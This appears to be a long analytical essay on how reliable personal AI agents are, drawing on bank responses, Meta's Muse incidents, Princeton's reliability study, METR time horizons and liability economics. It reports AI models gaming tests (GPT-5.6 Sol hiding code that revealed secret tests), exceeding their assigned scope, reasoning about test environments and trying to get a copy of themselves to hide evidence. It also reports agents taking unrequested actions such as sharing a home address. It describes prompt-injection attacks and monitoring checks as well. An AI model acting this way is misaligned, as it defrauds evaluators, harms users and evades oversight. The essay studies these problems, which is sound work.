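Banks have responded mainly by restricting access. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on October 22, 2026, reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent their login, but the banks still called the access unauthorized because most of them require people to log in themselves. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them.

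Mills' sources also described agents that contacted call centers or seemed to act without instructions. This is weak evidence that agents acted on their own, since the sources were anonymous and many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

If a customer's own agent moved the money, the customer probably bears the loss, but if a thief's agent did, the bank may owe a refund. A bank that can't tell which agent made the payment doesn't know which rule applies.

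Most banks allow agents read-only access to accounts or are moving toward it, as they already do for budgeting apps. An agent can still buy a shirt from a shop that has the customer's card saved, because the purchase doesn't require logging in to the bank. Card issuers could block these purchases too by refusing payments that agents make, but they would lose business from customers who want to shop this way.

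### Who has a reason to prevent mistakes

Users who bear the loss have the most reason to prevent mistakes but few ways to do it. They can limit the agent's access and read its confirmation prompts, though people often approve these by habit. The agent company can change the model and the harness, but it loses no money directly when an agent buys a customer an unwanted shirt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, asks who would repay a user whose agent was supposed to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars but lost it on an unauthorized bet, and writes that at present nobody has to.

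Suppose an agent company handles 10 million orders a month, and one in 1,000 goes wrong at an average cost of $30. Its users lose $300,000 a month in total, but no single user loses enough to sue. An extra check that costs one cent per order and catches half of the mistakes would cost $100,000 a month and prevent $150,000 in losses. The company would save $50,000 a month by adding the check if it had to cover the losses, but if users bear them, it would pay for the check and get none of the savings.

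Reputation gives companies some reason to act anyway. Meta contacted Matt Robb after his story about Muse spread. But reputation gives them less reason to act on small mistakes, which users may not notice or may blame on their own instructions.

The 1999 Act gives customers a right to cancel certain mistaken orders, which shops can't remove in their terms. The commissioners meant it to encourage shops to add safeguards such as a confirmation screen. A similar rule could make a company pay when its agent goes beyond the limits the user stated. The rule would need to depend on those limits and not just on whether the user clicked "approve". Otherwise companies could protect themselves by asking users to approve everything, and tired users would bear the losses again.

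If companies had to bear the loss, they might charge more or let their agents buy fewer things, and some users would falsely blame the agent for purchases they regretted. Signed mandates would help expose these claims, at least where the user had written down the relevant limit.

Companies could also offer refunds without waiting for a new law, as American Express has done. An agent company that covered wrong orders up to $200, for example, would have to count them and would have a direct reason to prevent them.

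## Do agents become more reliable as models improve?

Agents become more reliable as models improve, but more slowly than they get better at completing tasks. Newer models break fewer rules and estimate more accurately how often they are right, but they still often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Whether they also take fewer actions that nobody requested seems to depend on the release. OpenAI's models took more such actions in mid-2026 and then appear to have improved a lot.

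### Success rates and reliability

An agent's success rate is the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each complete 60% of their errands. The steady agent always gets the groceries, the dentist appointment and the electricity bill right, and always fails at refunds and train tickets. The erratic agent gets each of these five errands right three times out of five. A test that ran each errand once would probably give them similar scores. But the steady agent's user can delegate the first three errands and do the other two themselves, while the erratic agent's user has to check everything.

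A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Putting a document in the wrong folder counts as one failure, and so does permanently deleting it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure what success rates leave out. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

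- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules it was supposed to follow, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

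Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

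Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with five rewordings of each request, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changes to the data format. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then checked the records for broken rules.

Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once. Agents in real products often run with some randomness, so they may be less consistent than these results suggest.

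### The consistency formula

Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the task's five runs that succeeded. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

- If 5 of 5 runs succeed, *p* is 1 and the task scores 1.
- If 4 of 5 succeed, *p* is 0.8 and the task scores 0.6², or 0.36.
- If 3 of 5 succeed, *p* is 0.6 and the task scores 0.2², or 0.04.

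An agent with one task of each kind would have a success rate of 80% and a consistency of about 0.47. A task that fails every time also scores 1 for consistency, because the user knows what to expect. The steady agent with the five errands would therefore score 1 and the erratic agent 0.04, even though both succeed 60% of the time.

The scale is strict, since a single failure in five runs lowers a task's score by almost two-thirds. But with only five runs per task, an agent whose every attempt was a coin flip would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would have the same result four or five times by luck.

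An earlier version of the study had a mistake in this formula. It gave 0 to every task whose five runs didn't all agree, so four successes counted as no more consistent than three. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, four readers pointed this out and the final version corrects it. The earlier figures therefore understate how consistent agents were. The team also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from websites that hosted them.

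The 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87 for outcome consistency on the corrected scale, averaged over the two benchmarks. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80.0%, scores 0.85. The least accurate, with 16.7%, scores 0.80, mainly because it fails most tasks on every attempt.

### What improved in 24 months

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It rose only a little over 24 months of new models, while success rates climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models before them but no more reliable on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior may be easier in τ-bench's structured airline help-desk tasks than in GAIA's open-ended ones.

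Consistency was among the weakest areas. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well. Rewording the request caused more trouble, though how much depended on the model. A user should get the same result from "end my plan" as from "cancel my subscription", but with some agents they might not.

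Predictability improved only partly. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks could report 70% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, and the user still wouldn't know which tasks to check. For that, the agent also has to report higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, which researchers call discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

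For a personal agent, discrimination may well be more valuable than calibration. A harness could use it to pick out the three doubtful orders in a month, ask the user about those, and let the rest through. This would avoid much of the fatigue that makes people approve every request.

The clearest progress was in safety. The τ-bench agents had to avoid unauthorized changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify customers' identities, and resist customers who tried to get around the airline's policies. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, and serious violations were rare.

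Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. This is sensible, but the headline finding of small gains in reliability therefore leaves out safety, the dimension that improved most clearly and the one closest to what users of personal agents complain about.

The dashboard's figures are somewhat more hopeful than that headline. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and closely follows the success rate, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the 15 agents. The top agent falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the bottom agent. About three-quarters of the difference between them comes from predictability, which is 0.43 for the bottom agent and 0.84 for the top one. Consistency differs much less, at 0.72 and 0.82. Better models tend to be more reliable on this measure, mostly because their confidence better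 matches their results, and only slightly because they more often do the same thing each time.

Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. That gap is wider than the one between the most and least consistent of the 15 agents. Neither benchmark involves a person's own mailbox or calendar, and the researchers used only one harness for each. As of November 25, 2026, the dashboard had no models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show how the models in the latest personal agents would do.

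### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Some people would say that reliability doesn't need to be studied separately, because a model that succeeds at everything is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting certainty. On this view, developers should work on success rates, and reliability will improve as a result.

Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that this is right for a perfect model but of little use for real ones. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tests, and researchers keep building harder tests as models improve. Until agents succeed every time, two models with the same success rate may differ in how consistently they behave, and the more consistent model's failures are easier to find and fix.

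Agents are far from perfect, judging by late-2026 results. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model on Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard, passed 45.9% of the 122 difficult tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

The reply is weaker for everyday errands. Researchers replace tests that have become too easy, but a weekly grocery order doesn't get harder as models improve. Under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, the objection also seems to have some force well before an agent reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. At 60%, consistency could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 90% it is at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. So if models become good enough at ordering groceries, they will also order them consistently.

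But a high success rate doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures can do. In a rare failure, an agent might misfile a receipt, or it might post a bank balance in the company Slack. An agent can also complete a task but break a rule on the way. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already had the reference number. The caller was the real customer this time, but a thief could use the same shortcut. Even if every agent were highly capable, evaluators would still need to report broken rules and harm separately from success rates.

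### Half-lives for agents

Researchers have also studied reliability by measuring how long a task an agent can complete. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs agents on software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

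The philosopher Toby Ord's May 2025 paper, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. An agent may have the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, which is known in survival statistics as a constant hazard rate. Its success rate would then fall with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be its half-life.

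Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

1. On a 16-hour task, it has to get through two 8-hour stretches, so its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.
2. In general, its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/8.
3. For a 99% chance of success, *t*/8 has to be log(0.99)/log(0.5), which is about 0.0145, or 1/69.
4. The longest task it can do with 99% success is therefore 8 hours divided by 69, or about 7 minutes.

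An 8-hour task contains about 69 stretches of 7 minutes. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting through each one, its chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50%. We would expect this if a long task were a chain of small steps and the agent couldn't recover from a mistake in any of them.

In this model, all the horizons grow at the same rate. If a new release halves the chance of failing in each minute, the 50% horizon doubles from 8 hours to 16 and the 99% horizon doubles from 7 minutes to 14, so the ratio between them stays at 69. High reliability does arrive, but the 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach the 50% horizon's current length. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, which made the delay roughly four years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that on METR's current fit they double about every 129 days. At that rate, the delay would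 be a little over two years.

### What METR's data show

If the hazard rate were constant, an agent's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. The table compares this prediction with the figures Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
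| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Every ratio is higher than the 3.1 that Ord's model implies. The estimates are rough, and the range for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Reviewing its own statistical choices, METR (2026) said the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but that would still leave the lowest ratio at 3.6. Agents therefore seem to be dependable only on much shorter tasks than the model implied.

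Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a statistical model in which the hazard rate can change during a task. It adds a number, *k*, to Ord's formula, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon completes a *t*-hour task with probability 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/8)*ᵏ*. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so the agent is most likely to fail early. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones.

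A falling hazard rate helps on very long tasks, but if we hold the 50% horizon fixed, it makes short tasks less dependable because more of the failures come in the first few minutes. An agent with an 8-hour 50% horizon could do tasks of about 4 minutes with 99% success if *k* is 0.9, but only tasks of about 25 seconds if *k* is 0.6. A *k* of 0.6 also gives a ratio of 6.6 between the 50% and 80% horizons, which is in line with the table.

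Ord accepted the correction and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that 99% horizons are probably shorter than his first model suggested, but "deeply uncertain". METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but in Ord's comparison it predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Nobody has measured the true 99% horizon, so the 7-minute figure only illustrates how fast reliability can fall as tasks get longer.

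The data show much more clearly that the horizons grow together. METR says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and expects the same at higher levels of success. Hamilton found that newer models fail less often overall, but that *k* shows no clear link to how capable a model is. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 and the 80% horizon by 3.8. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe similar progress, writing that coding agents can now reliably do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, compared with under 10 minutes a year earlier.

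METR's result looks much better than the Princeton one, but both can be right. METR measures how long a task can be before success falls below a fixed level, and that length keeps increasing. Rabanser and colleagues measure how an agent behaves across a fixed set of tasks, including those near the limit of its ability, where its results vary most. For example, METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As models improve, the mixed results probably move to longer tasks but don't disappear.

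The same example counts against a literal reading of Ord's first model. METR runs each task six times. If every run on these tasks were a coin flip, all six would have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, but they did on about two-thirds. Agents consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look like a falling hazard rate even if the rate were constant within each task, so Hamilton's result may partly reflect the mixture. An errand that has gone well several times is therefore more likely to succeed again than the agent's average suggests, provided that nothing about it changes.

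These horizons are a poor guide to how well agents handle personal errands. METR's tasks are mostly software work with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks. Moving a dentist appointment takes a person a few minutes, but that time can't be compared directly with an agent's 12-hour horizon, because the person already knows whose appointment it is and which calendar entries can shift. METR's estimates of human time are meant for someone with little background, such as a new hire, who might need much longer to find all that out.

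METR's figures also stop before the newest models, as its last logged update is from May 2026. It warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of its tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026) couldn't give it a robust time horizon. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves out those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success.

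### Do newer models take fewer unrequested actions?

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task rules out. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hid code in its submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. In OpenAI's own comparison on real coding work, GPT-5.6 also went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Cheating on a test is only a rough measure of overstepping, but on both measures a more capable model did worse than the ones before it.

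The next generation seems to have reversed this. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes outside its assigned scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, so customers probably saw less of this behavior than the 48.2% figure suggests. GPT-6 Astra also resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

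Both releases brought more capable models, but one went further beyond its limits than its predecessor and the other apparently stayed within them, so capability alone can't explain the difference. What OpenAI trained and tested for may explain it better. noze says the company created the test after an incident involving agents with an impossible task, so it had a specific failure to fix before it released GPT-6. This fits the results from AuthorizationBench, where neither a higher completion rate nor more reasoning effort was associated with less overstepping overall.

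A model that scores 0.0% on one test may still go too far. METR warned in June that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. A model that can recognize a test might behave better in it than in someone's inbox. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how often GPT-6 Astra oversteps in real use, counted the same way as for GPT-5.6.

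The Princeton study's finding that the newest models broke fewer rules is the best evidence of a general improvement, because the study gave the same test to the most generations of models and its researchers don't work for the companies whose models they tested. But the finding comes from 26 airline tasks, and a language model judged the results.

Other tests compare models at only one date, so they can't show a trend. One is AuthorizationBench, which tested four models from 2026. Another is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026 as a public record of its safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

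The gaps between models on sale in the same month are so wide that a user's choice of model may matter more than waiting a year for the next one. The two Google results are weak evidence that Gemini improved between versions 3.8 and 4, because Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models and the two probably differ in size as well as generation. Running the next Flash model on the same 25 scenarios would be a fairer comparison.

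## What speaks for these being early problems, and what for their lasting?

Many of the failures reported so far are ordinary product faults that developers know how to fix, and shops, banks and operating systems are starting to adapt to agents. But users can't state every limit, attackers change their methods, and people hand over more work as they come to trust an agent. Total harm will fall only if the error rate falls faster than the number of actions grows.

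### What people expect, and what they stand to gain

On September 15, 2026, a week after Muse launched, Mark Zuckerberg said that competition and liability give AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* (2026) reports that he also said companies that neglect alignment could lose users, and cited Meta's decision to delay Muse as an example of building in safety. Zuckerberg has a large financial interest in this view. Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026) reports that he expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do.

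In *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) describes a June 2026 panel where several people who sell to shops, banks and shoppers gave their own forecasts.

| Speaker | Expectation | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Leventhal, Blackbird Labs | Shopping with agents will stop being clunky and become "impossible to resist". Until then, merchants will bear the cost of fraud. | His restaurant rewards company was about to let agents make reservations. |
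| Melissa Bridgeford, Wizard Commerce | The industry is coming round to letting agents buy things, but hasn't agreed on how to handle fraud, refunds and returns. | Her company makes shopping agents. |
| Norman Menz, Flare | Agents will make online fraud much worse, and people will use them before anyone has solved it. | His company sells cybersecurity. |
| Courtney Robinson, Akoya | Regulation will follow innovation. For now, companies are negotiating liability one contract at a time. | Her company runs a platform for sharing financial data. |
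| Matt Maher, M7 Innovations | Customers will demand refunds from shops for their agents' mistakes, whatever the terms say. | His firm does independent technology research. |

Most of these forecasts suit the speaker's business, though that doesn't make them wrong. Leventhal's remark about merchants is harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because restaurants and shops wouldn't welcome it. Part of the discussion is already out of date. Maher said customers couldn't easily get an agent to complete a purchase, and three months later Muse could pay with a one-time card number.

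People who don't sell agents tend to be more cautious. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents may behave in unexpected ways once people give them access to a lot of personal data. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, whose fellowship Microsoft funds, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and that the risk depends on which keys. Neither says how the risk will change over time.

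The developer Simon Willison predicted that 2026 would bring a security disaster for coding agents on the scale of the Challenger space shuttle accident. In a later post, he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.

Some large companies have shown what they expect of agents by keeping them out. Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site, and that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank won't let agents act in customers' accounts. Both companies have a security reason. Amazon also has a commercial one, because it earns money by showing ads to people who browse its site, and an agent may skip the ads.

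### How Meta has answered the Muse reports

Meta has explained the Muse incidents in several ways, and some of its explanations fit the idea of early faults better than others.

After Matt Robb's story spread in September, David Singleton of the Muse team wrote that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports before, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this in his own case, saying that Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

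Singleton's defense isn't very reassuring about the future. If Muse followed instructions and asked for permission in those earlier cases, there was no bug to fix. The users who complained had either asked for something they didn't want or approved something they didn't understand.

Meta's answer in November pointed more toward faults it can fix. A member of its Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse seemed to be hallucinating because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. The hallucinations tended to be about uncomfortable topics such as finances and security, and some people received updates on Bitcoin balances. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say who confirmed them, and three days earlier Reuters could not establish whether they were.

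If the explanation is right, Meta should be able to stop most of these messages by rewriting or removing the prompts. But the fault would then have come from a feature designed to bring people back to the app, and Meta has a commercial reason to keep some version of it.

The company also said that employees test Muse to give feedback on privacy safeguards, and that they use different versions from the public. If only employees saw a fault, that would be a sign that testing works. But the outside testers who worked with Reuters could also get Muse to read Signal messages, so at least that behavior wasn't limited to Meta's staff.

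Meta replied that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must confirm twice before Muse can see and control their screen. The first claim conflicts with the employee's statement that Muse had notification access by default.

### The case that time will help

The best reason for optimism is that many of the failures have known fixes. Many of these fixes, such as storing a user's standing rules where compaction can't remove them, are changes to the harness and don't require a better model. Muse and Dots reached the public only in September 2026, so their developers have had about three months to learn from customers.

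However, developers keep changing these products while they fix them, and each new connector, feature or model can introduce faults. If a company fixes ten faults a month and adds ten, its product is no safer at the end of the year. Mature software usually does better, mainly because its developers add features more slowly, but nobody in this market is slowing down yet.

The services that agents use are also changing. Payment companies are building ways to record what a user approved. According to Paul, Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over how agents use their data, after a magazine columnist accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac.

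But some companies are adapting by shutting agents out. This reduces harm, since an agent that can't shop at Amazon can't order the wrong thing there, but it also makes the agent less useful. Ma reports that network upgrades meant to keep agents out may have contributed to a recent surge in outages. Even a perfect standard would convey only what the user has expressed, and several of Kahn's panelists said that common standards have historically taken years, while customers want to use agents now.

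Users learn too. After the buyer left, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. Someone who has used an agent for a year will probably have a set of rules like this, and a good idea of which errands to do themselves.

But it may take an incident to prompt each rule. Robb's rule came after the buyer had waited outside for about 20 minutes and given him a negative rating, according to the timeline Muse gave him. It covers pickups but not, say, telling a buyer when the apartment will be empty. Users also have to notice mistakes to learn from them. A user who never finds out that an agent declined a dinner invitation will keep letting it handle invitations. New users also start with no experience.

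Zuckerberg's argument about competition holds where customers can see errors and switch. People would soon abandon an agent that emptied every inbox. But a user can't tell from a month's use whether an agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions or once in 100,000, so the safer product has no obvious advantage. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's tracker of cheating could help, if people choosing an agent look at them.

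So far, the bad publicity hasn't visibly hurt Muse. About a quarter of the people who set up accounts return each day, according to Meta figures that Paul cites. Heavy promotion may be hiding some of the damage, and three months is a short time for a reputation to form. The other half of Zuckerberg's argument, liability, is weaker. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, so the company has tried to avoid the pressure that he says will keep it careful. The man who came for Robb's keyboard also had no subscription, so he can't punish Meta by canceling one.

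### The case that the problems will last

Suppose a user asks an agent to invite the family to a birthday dinner. To state every limit, the user would have to mention that two of the cousins aren't speaking, that an uncle has stopped drinking and shouldn't get an invitation to a wine bar, and that the guest of honor reads the family calendar. Most people wouldn't think of these things until the invitations had gone out. A more capable model can guess better, but it can't know about the cousins unless someone tells it or it reads about them.

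Human assistants don't get a full list of limits either, and people still find them useful. They learn a family's habits over months, and an agent with a memory can do the same. Unlike a human assistant, an agent company can also use one user's bad experience to protect everyone else. After a stranger came to Robb's door, Meta could make Muse ask before it gives any buyer a home address. Most people would want that rule.

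Shared rules like this could remove many of the worst surprises. They work much less well for limits specific to one family. An agent that learned those limits by reading all of the family's messages would need the broad access that makes its other mistakes more serious.

An agent could also ask whenever it is unsure, but people use agents so they don't have to be available. If an agent stops at 11 p.m. to ask about a hotel, the user sees the question at breakfast, and the room may be gone by then.

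An agent could interrupt its user less often by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by agents running on the company's models and classifies only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 20 actions a day would have to ask about once every six days, which almost anyone could put up with. But nearly half of those actions were software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and sending such emails could be a large share of what an agent does when it answers someone's mail.

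An automated check can replace some of the questions. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The check blocked the attempt and brought in the user. This works well when there is a clear line between inside and outside, but less well in cases like the uncle and the wine bar.

Attacks differ from faults such as compaction bugs because attackers look for a new way in after developers fix the old one. Developers have had some success in responding. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Apollo Research also tested auto mode's check, using attacks that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it caught about half of the attacks it had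 previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

The Trajectory Labs attacks were designed against an older model, though, and even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks like normal preparation, but the program that fetches the files steals data. An agent that refused all such instructions couldn't do ordinary programming work.

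The last argument for the problems lasting is that people will delegate more as agents improve, and so lose some of the safety they have gained. This is harder to fix with a better product, because it doesn't depend on agents being bad at anything. Delegating more to a better agent is sensible, just as it is with an experienced employee, if people's trust grows no faster than the agent's reliability.

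### Errors, actions and total harm

A simple formula puts the two cases on the same footing:

**Expected harm = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × average cost**

Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Over 30 days it takes 600 actions, so the user can expect 0.6 errors a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%. If the user catches half of the errors in time and the rest cost $20 each, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × $20, or $6 a month, which many people would pay for an assistant.

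The 45% is probably too high, because agents tend to repeat the same mistakes on the same tasks. The errors would then fall on fewer people, each of whom would have more of them. The average of $6 wouldn't change.

Now suppose the agent is far better, and only one action in a million does harm that nobody catches. A user whose agent takes 20 actions a day would wait an average of 50,000 days, or about 137 years, for one of these. But with three million such users, the agent would take 60 million actions a day and do harm about 60 times a day, or roughly 22,000 times a year. Three million is a realistic number of users, since Veiga reported 10 million accounts, and a quarter of them would be about 2.5 million people a day. The 20 actions are a guess, because Meta hasn't published a figure.

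A company with this record could call every case an isolated incident while journalists found a new one every day, and both accounts would be fair.

Suppose developers then cut the error rate tenfold, to one harmful action in ten million. If the number of actions also rises tenfold, to 600 million a day, there are still 60 harmful actions a day. If the increase comes from having ten times as many users, each person's risk falls to a tenth of what it was. If it comes from the same people each delegating ten times as much, their individual risk stays the same, although they get ten times as much done.

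The other two terms can also get worse, because someone who trusts an agent checks less of its work and gives it more important jobs. If the error rate falls tenfold while the user delegates five times as many actions, the share of errors not caught rises from 50% to 80%, and the average cost of an error rises from $20 to $50, the user's expected loss doubles (0.1 × 5 × 1.6 × 2.5 = 2).

By the same formula, harm might fall over time even if models stop improving. Fixes to the harness lower the error rate, automated checks catch more of the errors, and undo and spending caps limit the damage from those that get through. Halving each of these three terms would cut harm to an eighth, enough to offset a sevenfold rise in use.

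An average cost can hide rare, expensive errors, though. If 99 errors cost $10 each and one costs $10,000, the average is about $110, but the single large error accounts for 91% of the total. A company that fixed the other 99 would get far fewer complaints but lose almost as much money. The formula also has no good way to put a dollar value on a leaked bank balance or a quarrel between cousins.

### How much people hand over with experience

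The best evidence on how trust changes comes from coding. For its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favorably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

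Both readings are reasonable. An increase from 5% to 9% of turns is large in relative terms, but about 91% of turns still run uninterrupted. If experienced users also give the agent longer jobs, each turn contains more actions, so they could interrupt less often per action than beginners do.

Some of the change may come from who keeps using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise could come from people finding the setting they had always wanted.

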